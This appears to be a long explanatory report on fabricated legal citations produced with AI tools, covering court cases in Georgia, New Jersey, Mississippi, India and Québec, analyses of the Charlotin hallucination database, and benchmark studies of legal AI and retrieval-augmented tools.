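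In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a wife asked the trial court to reopen the divorce judgment, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the suit. The court refused in an order that the husband's lawyer appeared to have written and that cited two nonexistent cases. When the wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal, the husband's lawyer responded with a brief containing 11 more citations that were either invented or irrelevant. The lawyer cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees.

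On June 30, 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allow. The judges inferred from the pattern of errors that someone had used generative AI, but the lawyer had not admitted it. The court did not establish whether the trial judge had looked up any of the cases before signing.

The Georgia Supreme Court faced the same problem ten months later in a murder case, and this time the lawyer admitted using AI. Land (2026) wrote the court's opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*. Payne, who had received a life sentence plus 13 years for murder, false imprisonment and a firearm offense, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, used AI software to draft the briefs opposing the request and a proposed order denying it. She did not verify the citations the software produced.

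The trial court denied Payne a new trial on September 12, 2025, in an order that Leslie had largely prepared. Nine of its citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. The order stood for six months while Payne appealed and Leslie filed another brief with bad citations.

The justices raised the problem at oral argument on March 18, 2026. They asked Leslie whether the citations had been in the version of the order she gave the trial court. She said she did not believe so, and added, "I did prepare an order. That order was revised." The justices pointed out that the same cases appeared in her brief to the trial court, so the judge was unlikely to have added them. Two days later they ordered a written explanation, and on March 27 she acknowledged using AI for the briefs and the proposed order.

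In her answer, Leslie also identified 12 more cases in her trial court briefs that did not support her claims, and she withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court. The justices found that one of the 12, *Bryant v. State*, appeared not to exist and was also cited in the signed order. They also found that the order cited *Hamm v. State*, which Leslie had not listed, for something it does not say. That brings the order's total to at least 11 bad citations. Checking whether each case existed would have exposed the invented ones in about 11 minutes.

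Land writes that the discovery took up "significant time and resources" and distracted the court from Payne's appeal. The opinion does not credit Payne's lawyers with any warning, although they had an obvious reason to look up the cases cited in an order that left their client with a life sentence.

The opinion also doesn't describe what the trial judge did before signing. If Leslie was right that someone revised her draft, a person in chambers may have edited the text without looking up the cases it cited, as the lawyer in *Farris* did with his AI-drafted brief. If nobody revised it, the judge may have signed it after barely reading it. The justices did order prosecutors to hand over any communication with the trial court about the proposed order, including any apology.

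The court suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months. To return, she must complete 12 extra hours of legal education on ethics, brief writing and the proper use of AI, and then petition for reinstatement. The court also admonished her and the district attorney's office. It vacated the trial court's order and told that court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. It imposed no penalty on the trial judge, and said that its ruling did not affect any proceedings that the state bar or the Judicial Qualifications Commission, which investigates Georgia judges, might bring.

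Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, dissented in part. She agreed with much of the opinion but would not have admonished the district attorney, who in LaGrua's view had to be able to trust her staff to work ethically. The district attorney had also apologized, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. The majority replied that it had admonished the office, not the district attorney personally, because Leslie filed the briefs on the office's behalf. LaGrua's argument resembles Morgan's in *Wadsworth*, that a supervisor cannot foresee an unverified filing from a trusted lawyer. The majority's answer is more convincing, because an office that files papers in its own name can require someone to look up the cases in them.

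The court also strongly encouraged Georgia's trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, keeping in mind that a lawyer may have used AI to write them, but it did not say how to review them. A judge who checks every citation loses some of the time saved by having a lawyer draft the order, but confirming that the cited authorities exist would still take much less time than writing the order from scratch.

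### AI research by an intern in New Jersey

Student interns often help a federal judge's law clerks research and draft rulings, so errors can enter an order even when neither side's lawyers cited anything false.

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion in *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation*, a suit by investors against a drug company. The defense lawyers wrote to him on July 22 about errors in the opinion. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later sent Neals a letter that summarized the lawyers' complaints and asked for an explanation (Grassley, 2025). According to the complaints, the opinion quoted the company as saying it had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing," but the source it cited contained no such statement. The opinion also attributed quotations to court decisions that did not contain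 them, and said that judges had denied motions to dismiss that they had granted.

The errors on that list are false quotations and misrepresented authorities. None involves a nonexistent case, so checking only that the cases existed would not have caught them. Someone would have had to open the decisions, although seeing whether a judge granted or denied a motion rarely takes long. Neals was deciding whether to dismiss the investors' suit, and each mistake about an outcome made an earlier decision look more favorable to the investors than it was.

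Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the defense letter and issued a replacement on August 19, again refusing to dismiss the suit. In October, Neals (2025) gave his account in a letter to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which was to pass it on to Grassley. He wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. The judge's policy already banned using generative AI to research or draft opinions, but he had communicated it only orally. The intern's law school also prohibited this use of AI.

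Neals said every draft opinion in his chambers normally went through several levels of review, including cite-checking software whose results his clerks were told to verify. He said this one was an early draft that reached the docket, the court's public record of the case, before that review. He has since put the AI ban in writing and strengthened the review process, though his letter does not describe the added steps.

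Neals and Grassley disagreed about how openly the court had corrected the record. Grassley wrote that the August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals pointed to a footnote in the August opinion, which said the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrawn it. Grassley was wrong, but the footnote as Neals quotes it does not mention false quotations or AI, so someone who read only the August opinion would not have learned why the first one was withdrawn.

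### A restraining order in Mississippi

On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in southern Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. The emergency ruling blocked House Bill 1193, a new state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and universities, until the court could hold a fuller hearing.

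*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors that the appeals court later identified in Wingate's order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two officials who had not been sued in those roles. It stated without evidence that the law had already led three institutions to cancel programs. It quoted four phrases, including "critical race theory," that are not in the law. It also relied on declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who did not appear in the record.

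The false plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). Both groups might plausibly have joined such a suit, but comparing the order with the first page of the complaint would have shown that they had not.

On July 22, the state's lawyers asked Wingate to clarify the order, and the other side did not object. The next day he removed it from the docket and substituted a corrected version still dated July 20. The state then asked him to restore the original to the public record. He refused on August 1 and attributed the problems to clerical errors. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* quotes his response in its title.

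Wingate gave a fuller explanation only after Grassley wrote to him as well. In a letter of October 21, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, the judge said an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review. Wingate said he had removed the order from public view so that nobody would cite it in later cases.

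That description of the clerk's work does not fit the errors very well. A docket summary should have named the right plaintiffs and had no reason to include precedents from other courts. Either Perplexity got the docket badly wrong and the clerk used it for more than a summary, or some of the false material came from elsewhere. Wingate did not say which errors the tool had produced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* went further than either judge's letter. It said both judges had admitted their staff used AI "to draft error-ridden orders," though Neals had described using AI for research and Wingate had described using it to help with a draft.

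Wingate's description of the errors as clerical is also hard to accept. He said he meant a failure to confirm certain information, not a mistake in the core legal reasoning. But a court that blocks a law before trial needs evidence that the law is likely to cause serious harm in the meantime. A judge would rely on evidence like four sworn statements and three canceled programs to find that harm, and the order had no basis for either.

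### How a nonexistent case survived the correction

The corrected order still contained a fabricated citation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) gives it as *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, 503 F.2d 422, 426–27 (4th Cir. 1974), and says that no case seems to exist under that name or at that citation. The citation looks ordinary because Norfolk, Virginia, is within the Fourth Circuit, its school board was a party to real desegregation cases there, the volume number fits the year, and there is a pincite.

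Nobody involved has publicly explained how *Cousins* survived, but the state's request for a correction suggests a reason. Magnolia Tribune, a Mississippi news site, reported that the request covered the wrong parties, the unsupported allegations, the false quotations from the law and the four missing declarations. It did not list *Cousins* among the problems. The state's lawyers could recognize the listed errors because they knew who had sued them and what the statute said, but they would have had to look up *Cousins*, cited as a 1974 decision from another circuit, to learn that it was fake.

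Wingate's chambers then had a list of errors and replaced the order within a day. Most likely, someone fixed the listed errors and did not check the rest. The lawyers in *Lacey* did the same when they replaced only the two citations the special master had asked about.

Reporters at the news outlet Mississippi Today found the fake case five days after the corrected order appeared, and the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, repeated their finding two days later. No further correction followed. Wingate did not mention *Cousins* in his October letter, although the citation had been publicly questioned for almost three months. By then he had replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the case is decided, so fixing the old order may have seemed pointless.

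### The Fifth Circuit takes the case away

Mississippi appealed the injunction to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the judges asked at oral argument whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the outcome. Arrington reports that the panel also raised *Cousins*.

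On October 22, 2026, the appeals court vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's court to reassign the case. In the opinion, Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and accused Wingate of issuing "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications." He added that Wingate's court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. In a footnote, he wrote that the panel was lucky to be able to read the original order, which survived in the public file only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

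Fabrication was not the only ground for the decision. The false parties, quotations and declarations were in the restraining order, but the appeal concerned the later injunction. Robinson reports that the majority also based its decision on what it considered the lower court's misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. Errors like those could have occurred without AI, and they might have been enough on their own for a court to reverse the injunction. The decision therefore does not show what an appeals court would do about an otherwise sound ruling that cited one invented case.

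Only two of the three judges endorsed the opinion's harsh language. The third, Judge Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case. The panel left the constitutionality of the law to the next judge, with about ten pages of instructions, and did not sanction Wingate. Reassignment is still a serious rebuke to a sitting judge. The Fifth Circuit calls it an extraordinary power that it rarely uses, and it found that the case met both of its tests for reassignment.

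The decision also affected people who had no part in the drafting. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues, and the teachers, students and parents who had won the injunction must start over before a new judge. Similarly, Payne must wait for the trial court to issue a new order before any court decides whether she should get a new trial.

### Decisions outside the United States

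The same thing has happened in other legal systems. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award over fabricated authorities. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties choose instead of a court. Québec law does not let judges reconsider the merits of an award, so a party who finds an invented case in one cannot appeal because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The party has to persuade a court to annul the award on narrower grounds, such as a serious procedural flaw.

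In August 2025, a junior civil judge in the Indian city of Vijayawada cited four nonexistent rulings in an order in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, a property dispute. The order rejected the defendants' objections, and they challenged it in the Andhra Pradesh High Court. The judge reported that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the citations were real.

The High Court accepted that she had acted in good faith. It left her order in place because it considered the order's legal principles correct, even though the cases were fake. The defendants then went to India's Supreme Court, which said in February 2026 that basing a decision on fake judgments would be misconduct, not merely an error in decision-making.

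The two Indian courts disagreed about whether a fake citation matters when the legal point it supports is correct. The High Court's approach spares the parties from relitigating a point that would come out the same way. But a judge cites a case to explain to the losing side why it lost, and that side cannot test the explanation if the case does not exist. The Georgia courts vacated the rulings in *Shahid* and *Payne* without first asking whether those rulings might have been right anyway.

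### Did the drafts really skip review?

Neals and Wingate both said that their review procedures had not failed, because nobody had applied them. If that is true, their cases provide little evidence about whether clerks and judges can catch invented citations when they look. The other cases don't provide it either, since nobody has documented a review that took place and missed the errors.

| Order | Who caught the errors | When | Was there a review? |
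|---|---|---|---|
| *Shahid* | The losing party | On appeal | Not established |
| *Payne* | Georgia Supreme Court | About 6 months later | Not established |
| *CorMedix* | The losing party | 22 days later | Skipped, according to the judge |
| Mississippi, original order | The losing party | 2 days later | Skipped, according to the judge |
| Mississippi, corrected order | Reporters | 5 days later | No explanation given |
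| Vijayawada | The losing party | After the ruling | The judge trusted the AI tool |

The judges' account is plausible for the two original rulings. A clerk who compared Wingate's first order with the complaint would almost certainly have noticed the 11 extra plaintiffs. In New Jersey, Neals took 27 days to issue a replacement, about as long as one would expect if the June opinion was an early draft that still needed work. Press reports from the summer of 2025, which Grassley quotes, cited an unnamed person who said, more than two months before Neals wrote his letter, that the *CorMedix* opinion had gone out before review. That person may have been repeating what people in Neals's chambers believed.

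Still, the evidence for the account is weaker than in most of the lawyers' cases. Schwartz's story changed when Castel questioned him at a hearing. Neither letter was written under oath, and neither judge who wrote one faced public questioning or released earlier drafts or emails that could show who sent the document out and when. The letters are also not fully independent. They are dated one day apart, both contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed," and they describe the normal review process in almost the same words. The judges may have shared a template or an adviser. The account could still be true, but the second letter adds little support to the first.

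The judges also had a reason to prefer this explanation. A draft that skipped review would be one mistake, and the chambers' other opinions would probably be sound. But if the clerks and the judge reviewed the draft and missed the errors, lawyers would have reason to recheck everything else the chambers had issued.

Neither letter explains how an early draft became a court order. A judge ordinarily approves a ruling before staff put it on the docket. Either Neals and Wingate, as the last reviewers, approved these rulings without noticing the problems, or someone on their staff was able to issue a decision in a federal judge's name without the judge's approval. Both would be more basic failures than a missed cite check.

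The corrected Mississippi order is the strongest evidence against Wingate's account that the mistake was "the posting of a draft opinion instead of a final one." If a reviewed final version had existed, his chambers could have posted it on July 23. But the order posted that day cited *Cousins*, a nonexistent case that an existence check would have caught. Either the replacement skipped the normal review, even though the court already knew that the first order was full of errors, or the review missed the fabricated case. Skipped review might explain the July 20 order, but skipping it again three days later would be much harder to excuse as an accident.

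The new procedures in the two chambers mostly add checks. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Both judges said the process had broken down when rulings were put on the docket, but neither judge's letter describes a new control over who can do that. Wingate's printing rule may still help keep unfinished drafts off the docket, because staff can see when the printed cases are missing. It would also have caught *Cousins*, which staff could not have printed because the case does not exist.

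Parties cannot see whether a judge's staff follow such rules. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* predicts that some judges who delegate much of their work to clerks will not add the necessary checks, and advises litigants to look for hallucinations in any decision that goes against them. Checking costs much less than an appeal. The winning side has little reason to look, and in *Shahid* and *Payne* its lawyer had apparently supplied the fake cases.

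## What the counts of court decisions show and leave out

In every case described so far, somebody caught the fabricated citations and a court wrote about them. Several people count such cases, and their totals have risen steeply since *Mata*. Most of the counts rely at least partly on the list kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris.

### What gets into Charlotin's database

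Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions from courts and tribunals around the world. A decision qualifies if it discusses a party's use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that the party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not supposed to be enough, but Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use, which he calls a judgment call. In one such entry, from a federal court in Tennessee, the judge noted the defendant's complaint about nonexistent cases and then dismissed the suit for an unrelated reason.

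The database counts decisions, so a brief with one invented case and a brief with 20 usually produce one entry each, and a fake citation that a judge silently ignores produces none. "Hallucinated material" also covers more than fabricated citations. One early entry concerns a Brazilian lawyer who attached to an election filing a fable co-written with ChatGPT. Of 50 consecutive entries that Charlotin lists for 4 to 17 November 2025, 11 record nothing fabricated, only errors such as false quotations and misrepresented authorities.

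Charlotin began the list in April 2025 and invites readers to send him decisions and credits some of them by name. According to a *New York Times* article that Currier excerpted on a copyright blog, many lawyers have helped, including Freund and Schaefer. They set alerts on services such as LexisNexis for phrases like "fabricated cases" and then read the opinions that turn up. A decision is easier to find this way if a research service carries it and the judge used the expected words.

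Each row gives the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool, the number of errors of each kind, the outcome and any payment. Many of these fields contain little information. In the November run, only four of the 50 entries name a tool, and most of the others are marked "Implied." The outcome is blank for 21 entries and a warning for another 11.

Charlotin also has a commercial interest in the subject. He developed PelAIkan, an automated reference checker, and promotes it on the same page as the database. The checker has a free tier and paid plans (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A higher total helps sell it, so his judgment calls deserve some scrutiny. But he publishes his inclusion rule and lets anyone download the data, and outsiders have compared his totals with other lists.

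### The totals

The database held 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, an increase of about five a day. In mid-November, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) put the total at more than 2,000 and said most of the decisions involved people representing themselves.

The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill, which sells legal data and downloaded the file on 12 October. Of the 2,184 entries, 1,492 were American. Pro se litigants accounted for 885 of those (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%); the rest involved experts, judges and others. The entries involving American lawyers, counted by date of decision, rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 465, more than twice the 2025 figure.

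Pro se litigants bring about 17% of federal civil cases but account for three-fifths of the entries. In October 2025, the American part of the file had 160 pro se cases and 117 involving lawyers and paralegals, so 58% were pro se. Among the entries added over the next year, the figure was about 61%. Liu and colleagues write that the pro se share has risen steadily every year, but this recent increase is small. Entries involving lawyers, who have training and usually a research subscription, have increased almost as fast as those involving people who have neither.

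The file records no payment by most of the lawyers in it. Vaquill found a payment of more than $1 in 158 of the 587 entries (27%) and a professional sanction in 116 (20%). Some entries have both, so at least 53% have neither. The median payment was $3,000 among entries with a payment and zero across all 587. The largest payment was $110,204, in *Couvrette*, and 69 were $5,000 or more.

These amounts mix penalties with the other side's legal costs. A Colorado entry for $28,000, for example, combines a $3,000 fine with $25,000 in costs. Vaquill left out amounts of $1 because at least some seem to be placeholders, such as the "1 USD" listed beside a costs order in a Texas bankruptcy entry. Some entries record only an order to show cause, so a penalty may have followed.

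### Do other counts agree?

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared Charlotin's list with the warnings that the two main research services, Lexis and Westlaw, attach to decisions discussing suspected fake citations. In early June, Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, Lexis had flagged 889 and Westlaw 797. The three lists use different rules, and the library did not report how many decisions appear on all of them. Still, totals this close make it unlikely that Charlotin is inflating his list much or missing most of the written decisions that the services carry.

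The lists differ most for state courts. Charlotin had about 340 state cases, compared with 216 on Lexis and 152 on Westlaw. All three lists contain mostly federal cases, although state and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil litigation. Many state cases involve small debts or evictions, with few briefs and few citations, so they probably contain fewer fakes on average. But many state trial judges rule from the bench or in short orders that no research service collects. *Shahid*, the Georgia divorce case, came to light only because the wife appealed.

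Other counts show the same rise. Bloomberg Law's own analysis of court opinions, *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), found a sevenfold increase in 2025. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counted more than 220 federal cases in the first three months of 2026. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reported 111 Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations. The Princeton compilation of more than 1,000 filings is a weaker check because Liu and colleagues combined filings they found themselves with Charlotin's data.

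Together, these lists make it very likely that courts are writing about fabricated citations much more often than they did in 2024. The lists can't show how much more often lawyers are filing such citations, because they all start from what judges wrote.

### Which lawyers appear in the record

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, which Pfefferkorn published at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in October 2025, uses the database to examine what kinds of lawyers courts were catching. Pfefferkorn downloaded the American entries involving lawyers and paralegals, removed three that did not belong, and read the court orders for the remaining 114. When an order did not name the lawyer's firm, she looked up the docket. She took firm sizes from websites and directories, and sometimes had to guess that a lawyer practiced alone.

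The 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices, since some briefs came from more than one firm:

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solo practice | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–700 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Ninety percent were therefore solo or small practices. The two largest firms were Morgan & Morgan and K&L Gates, from *Wadsworth* and *Lacey*.

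Whether 90% is high depends on how many litigators work in such firms. Pfefferkorn says only that small and solo practices dominate the profession. According to old American Bar Foundation figures, about half of lawyers in private practice worked alone in 2005, and another quarter worked in firms of 2 to 20. If three-quarters of litigators work in small practices, then a small-firm litigator was about 3.5 times as likely to appear in the sample as one at a larger firm. But large firms employ many lawyers who negotiate deals and never file a brief, so the small-firm share of litigators is probably higher than three-quarters. If it is 85%, the ratio falls to 1.9, and if it is 91%, the two groups were equally likely to appear.

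So small practices are probably overrepresented, but by less than the 90% figure suggests. Any real gap would have more than one explanation. Solo lawyers may have nobody to check their work and, like Schwartz, may lack a full Westlaw subscription. They may also be more likely to get caught, because a solo lawyer suing a corporation faces a defense team with the staff to look up every case, while a large firm may find its own fake citations before filing.

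The same doubt applies to the split between plaintiffs' and defense lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 64 cases and defense lawyers in 35, while 15 cases fit neither label. Most lawsuits have lawyers on both sides, so a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. It could mean that plaintiffs' lawyers use AI more or check it less, or that defense lawyers are better at finding an opponent's mistakes.

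The AI tool was named in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI products in six and Anthropic's Claude in five. A year later, Vaquill found much the same pattern in 587 entries. Courts or lawyers had named a tool in 117 of them. About half of those 117 involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involved products sold to lawyers. These figures don't show which tools are more reliable, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with each one. ChatGPT could lead the list because more lawyers use it.

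The sample also contains fewer separate failures than cases. Five lawyers were involved in more than one case, and one of them was responsible for four in 30 days.

### Four numbers multiplied together

An entry in the database is the end of a chain. A lawyer files a document, a fabricated citation survives in it, somebody notices, and a court writes about it. So:

recorded cases = filings × share containing a surviving fake × chance that someone notices × chance that a court writes about it

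Only the result is known. For American lawyers it was 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, an increase of almost 15 times. Suppose that in 2024 lawyers filed 2.8 million documents, that 0.2% contained a surviving fake, that someone noticed 5% of those, and that courts wrote about 5% of the ones noticed. That gives 5,600 documents with fakes, 280 that someone noticed and 14 decisions. The inputs are invented, but a rise in any one of them could produce the 207 decisions of 2025:

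| Factor | Assumed for 2024 | Needed for 207 if nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Filings by lawyers | 2.8 million | 41 million |
| Share with a surviving fake | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Chance that someone notices | 5% | 74% |
| Chance that a court writes about it | 5% | 74% |

In the second row, lawyers became 15 times as likely to file a fake citation. In the last two rows, lawyers behaved as before, but opponents and judges became more alert or less forgiving. The factors could also have risen together. If each of the last three grew to 2.5 times its earlier value, the result would be about 219. Each of the three would have to rise by less than a third to get from 207 to the 2026 pace of 465.

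More filing explains part of the growth in counted decisions involving pro se litigants, but almost none of the growth in those involving lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases and compared the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. New cases brought by lawyers fell from an average of 31,654 a quarter to 30,637, while cases brought by pro se plaintiffs rose 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423. Each case can also generate many documents. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that by mid-2025, docket entries from the first 180 days of pro se cases had reached two and a half times their earlier level.

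The share of filings with a fake citation probably rose, because people are using AI to draft far more documents. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. If lawyers' use of AI grew that much and they checked their citations as well as before, the growth alone could account for a 15-fold rise in fakes. Newer models add to the risk because they put more citations in each document and cite less familiar cases, as Liu and colleagues found.

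Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that AI-text detectors produce false alarms and miss paraphrased text. False alarms seem rare in this sample, since the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. Missed text is harder to rule out and would make the 18% figure too low. The sample also consists of complaints rather than briefs, and complaints often contain few case citations.

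Nobody has measured the chance that someone notices a fake, but it has probably risen. A judge who could not find a cited case in 2022 might have assumed a typing error. Since *Mata*, the same judge has had reason to suspect a chatbot, and free lookup tools have made the search easier. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing counsel often raise the problem and that judges sometimes find it themselves. People are also likely to notice the most blatant fakes. In a Texas case that Bloomberg Law describes, a lawyer's brief cited only one real decision, which the other side had supplied.

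The chance that a court writes about a fake could rise or fall. Judges angry about fakes may want to make an example of someone. But the judge in that Texas case complained that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations, let alone for reading the growing case law about them. If fakes become routine, judges may start striking the citation without writing about it. The counts would then fall even as the number of fakes kept rising.

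Charlotin's list also depends on a fifth factor, the chance that he or a contributor finds the decision. He started the list in April 2025, so the low figures for 2023 and 2024 come from searching for past decisions, while people were already watching for later ones. The gap between 14 and 207 is probably too large for this to be the main cause, especially since Bloomberg Law found a steep rise in its own search of court opinions.

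### What no count supplies

The 361 entries for 2026 set a minimum but no useful maximum. If courts wrote about 90% of the filings with surviving fakes, there were about 400 such filings; if they wrote about 1%, there were 36,100. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) made this point when the worldwide total was 719. It called that total a drop in the ocean of American litigation and guessed that the number would stay relatively small even with undetected cases added. That may be right, but the database contains no evidence for or against it.

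The other missing number is how many AI-assisted filings lawyers checked properly. Suppose 5,000 filings in a year contained fake citations. If lawyers had used AI on 500,000 filings, 99% of those would have contained none. If they had used it on 10,000, half would have contained fakes. The database would look identical in both cases, even though they would justify very different opinions of lawyers' habits.

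Estimates of AI use could eventually supply part of the answer, but they are still rough. In November 2026, researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and RegLab published a study of complaints in four state courts. They found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from near zero in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that the result also held for San Francisco and excluded debt collection cases.

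The same study shows how uncertain such figures are. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints. To correct for this, the researchers used filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI text. They then measured how many new complaints resembled those examples more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT. But the examples all come from people who got caught, and a lawyer who rewrites and checks an AI draft may produce a document that looks quite different. The method could therefore miss the careful users whose numbers would matter most here.

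### Looking for fakes that nobody reported

Shah and Levy sampled complaints at random and the Stanford researchers worked from court files, but both groups were looking for AI-written text. Nobody appears to have published a count of the fabricated citations in a random sample of court filings or in a whole docket.

Medical researchers have done something similar in their own field. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a study in *The Lancet* in which a Columbia University team built an automated checker and ran it on 2.5 million papers. Of the 97.1 million references it verified, 4,046 were probably fake, or about one in 24,000, and the rate rose 12-fold from 2023 through 2025. The rise can't be due to readers becoming more vigilant, because the team checked all the papers instead of waiting for complaints.

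A scan like that can badly overcount fake citations when they are rare. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined the reference lists of 50 surveys of research on language models. The first version reported that 17% of the references were fake. The corrected version found about 0.14%, because most of the apparent fakes came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the citations.

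Court filings would be even harder to check with free tools, because CourtListener has no match for about one citation in ten, even in briefs from before chatbots. If one citation in 1,000 is now fabricated, a search for 100,000 citations would fail to match the 100 fakes and about 10,000 others that are probably real, so only about 1% of the unmatched citations would be fabricated. A researcher would need Westlaw or Lexis, or people to check each unmatched citation.

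A random sample of 3,000 motions by lawyers would avoid most of that work. If each motion had 15 citations and each check took a minute, confirming that all 45,000 citations exist would take 750 hours, plus extra time for the ones that are hard to find. If 0.2% of the motions contained a fabricated citation, the sample would turn up about six. With so few, the true share could lie anywhere from about 0.07% to 0.44%, but that range is far narrower than the one the current counts allow. The researcher could also read the dockets in those six cases to see whether an opponent or a judge had ever objected.

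## Tests of how often AI tools invent or misstate legal authority

Court records contain only the fabricated citations that somebody caught, so researchers measure how often AI tools produce them by giving a tool a fixed set of legal questions or drafting tasks and checking what it writes. The error rates they report range from close to zero to 88%. Some of that range reflects real differences between tools, but much of it comes from what each test counts as an error. The lower figures mostly count citations to law that does not exist, while the higher ones count any answer that gets the law or the facts wrong.

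In an early study, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and three colleagues asked general-purpose models questions about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the study's hallucination rates as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Meta's Llama 2. A later paper by some members of Dahl's team gives the highest rate as 82%.

Even those rates may be too low for one task, stating a case's main holding from its citation and year. Dahl's team asked the same model twice and counted a hallucination if the two answers conflicted, so a model that gave the same wrong answer twice passed. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers against Westlaw. The original method had passed 115, but only 42 of the 300 were right, so it had missed at least 73 errors. All of these models are now long out of date.

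### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Legal publishers offered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as the solution to hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations." Casetext, which developed CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, said its product "does not make up facts." Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on content from Westlaw, which it owns.

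RAG lets a language model consult documents before it answers, like a student in an open-book exam:

1. The software turns the user's question into a search. Many systems use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. It searches a database of cases, statutes and other legal material, and selects the passages that match best.
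3. It adds those passages to the model's prompt, along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the documents. Some products then run further checks, such as confirming that each citation leads to a document in the database.

If a user asks what year a court decided an obscure case, for instance, a RAG system looks up the case and gives the model a record that contains the date.

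This should prevent most invented cases, because the model is given real ones to work from. But each step can still go wrong, as Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) show in *Hallucination-Free?* with answers from commercial products. They asked Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis research chatbot, about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real order from a federal court in Virginia, written by a different judge. The order probably looked like a good match because it used the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words and the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

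Similar wording also doesn't show whether a rule is still the law. A court that overrules a decision usually has to describe it first, so the overruling case closely matches a search for the old rule. Lexis+ AI described a California rule from *Arturo D.* on vehicle searches as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned it.

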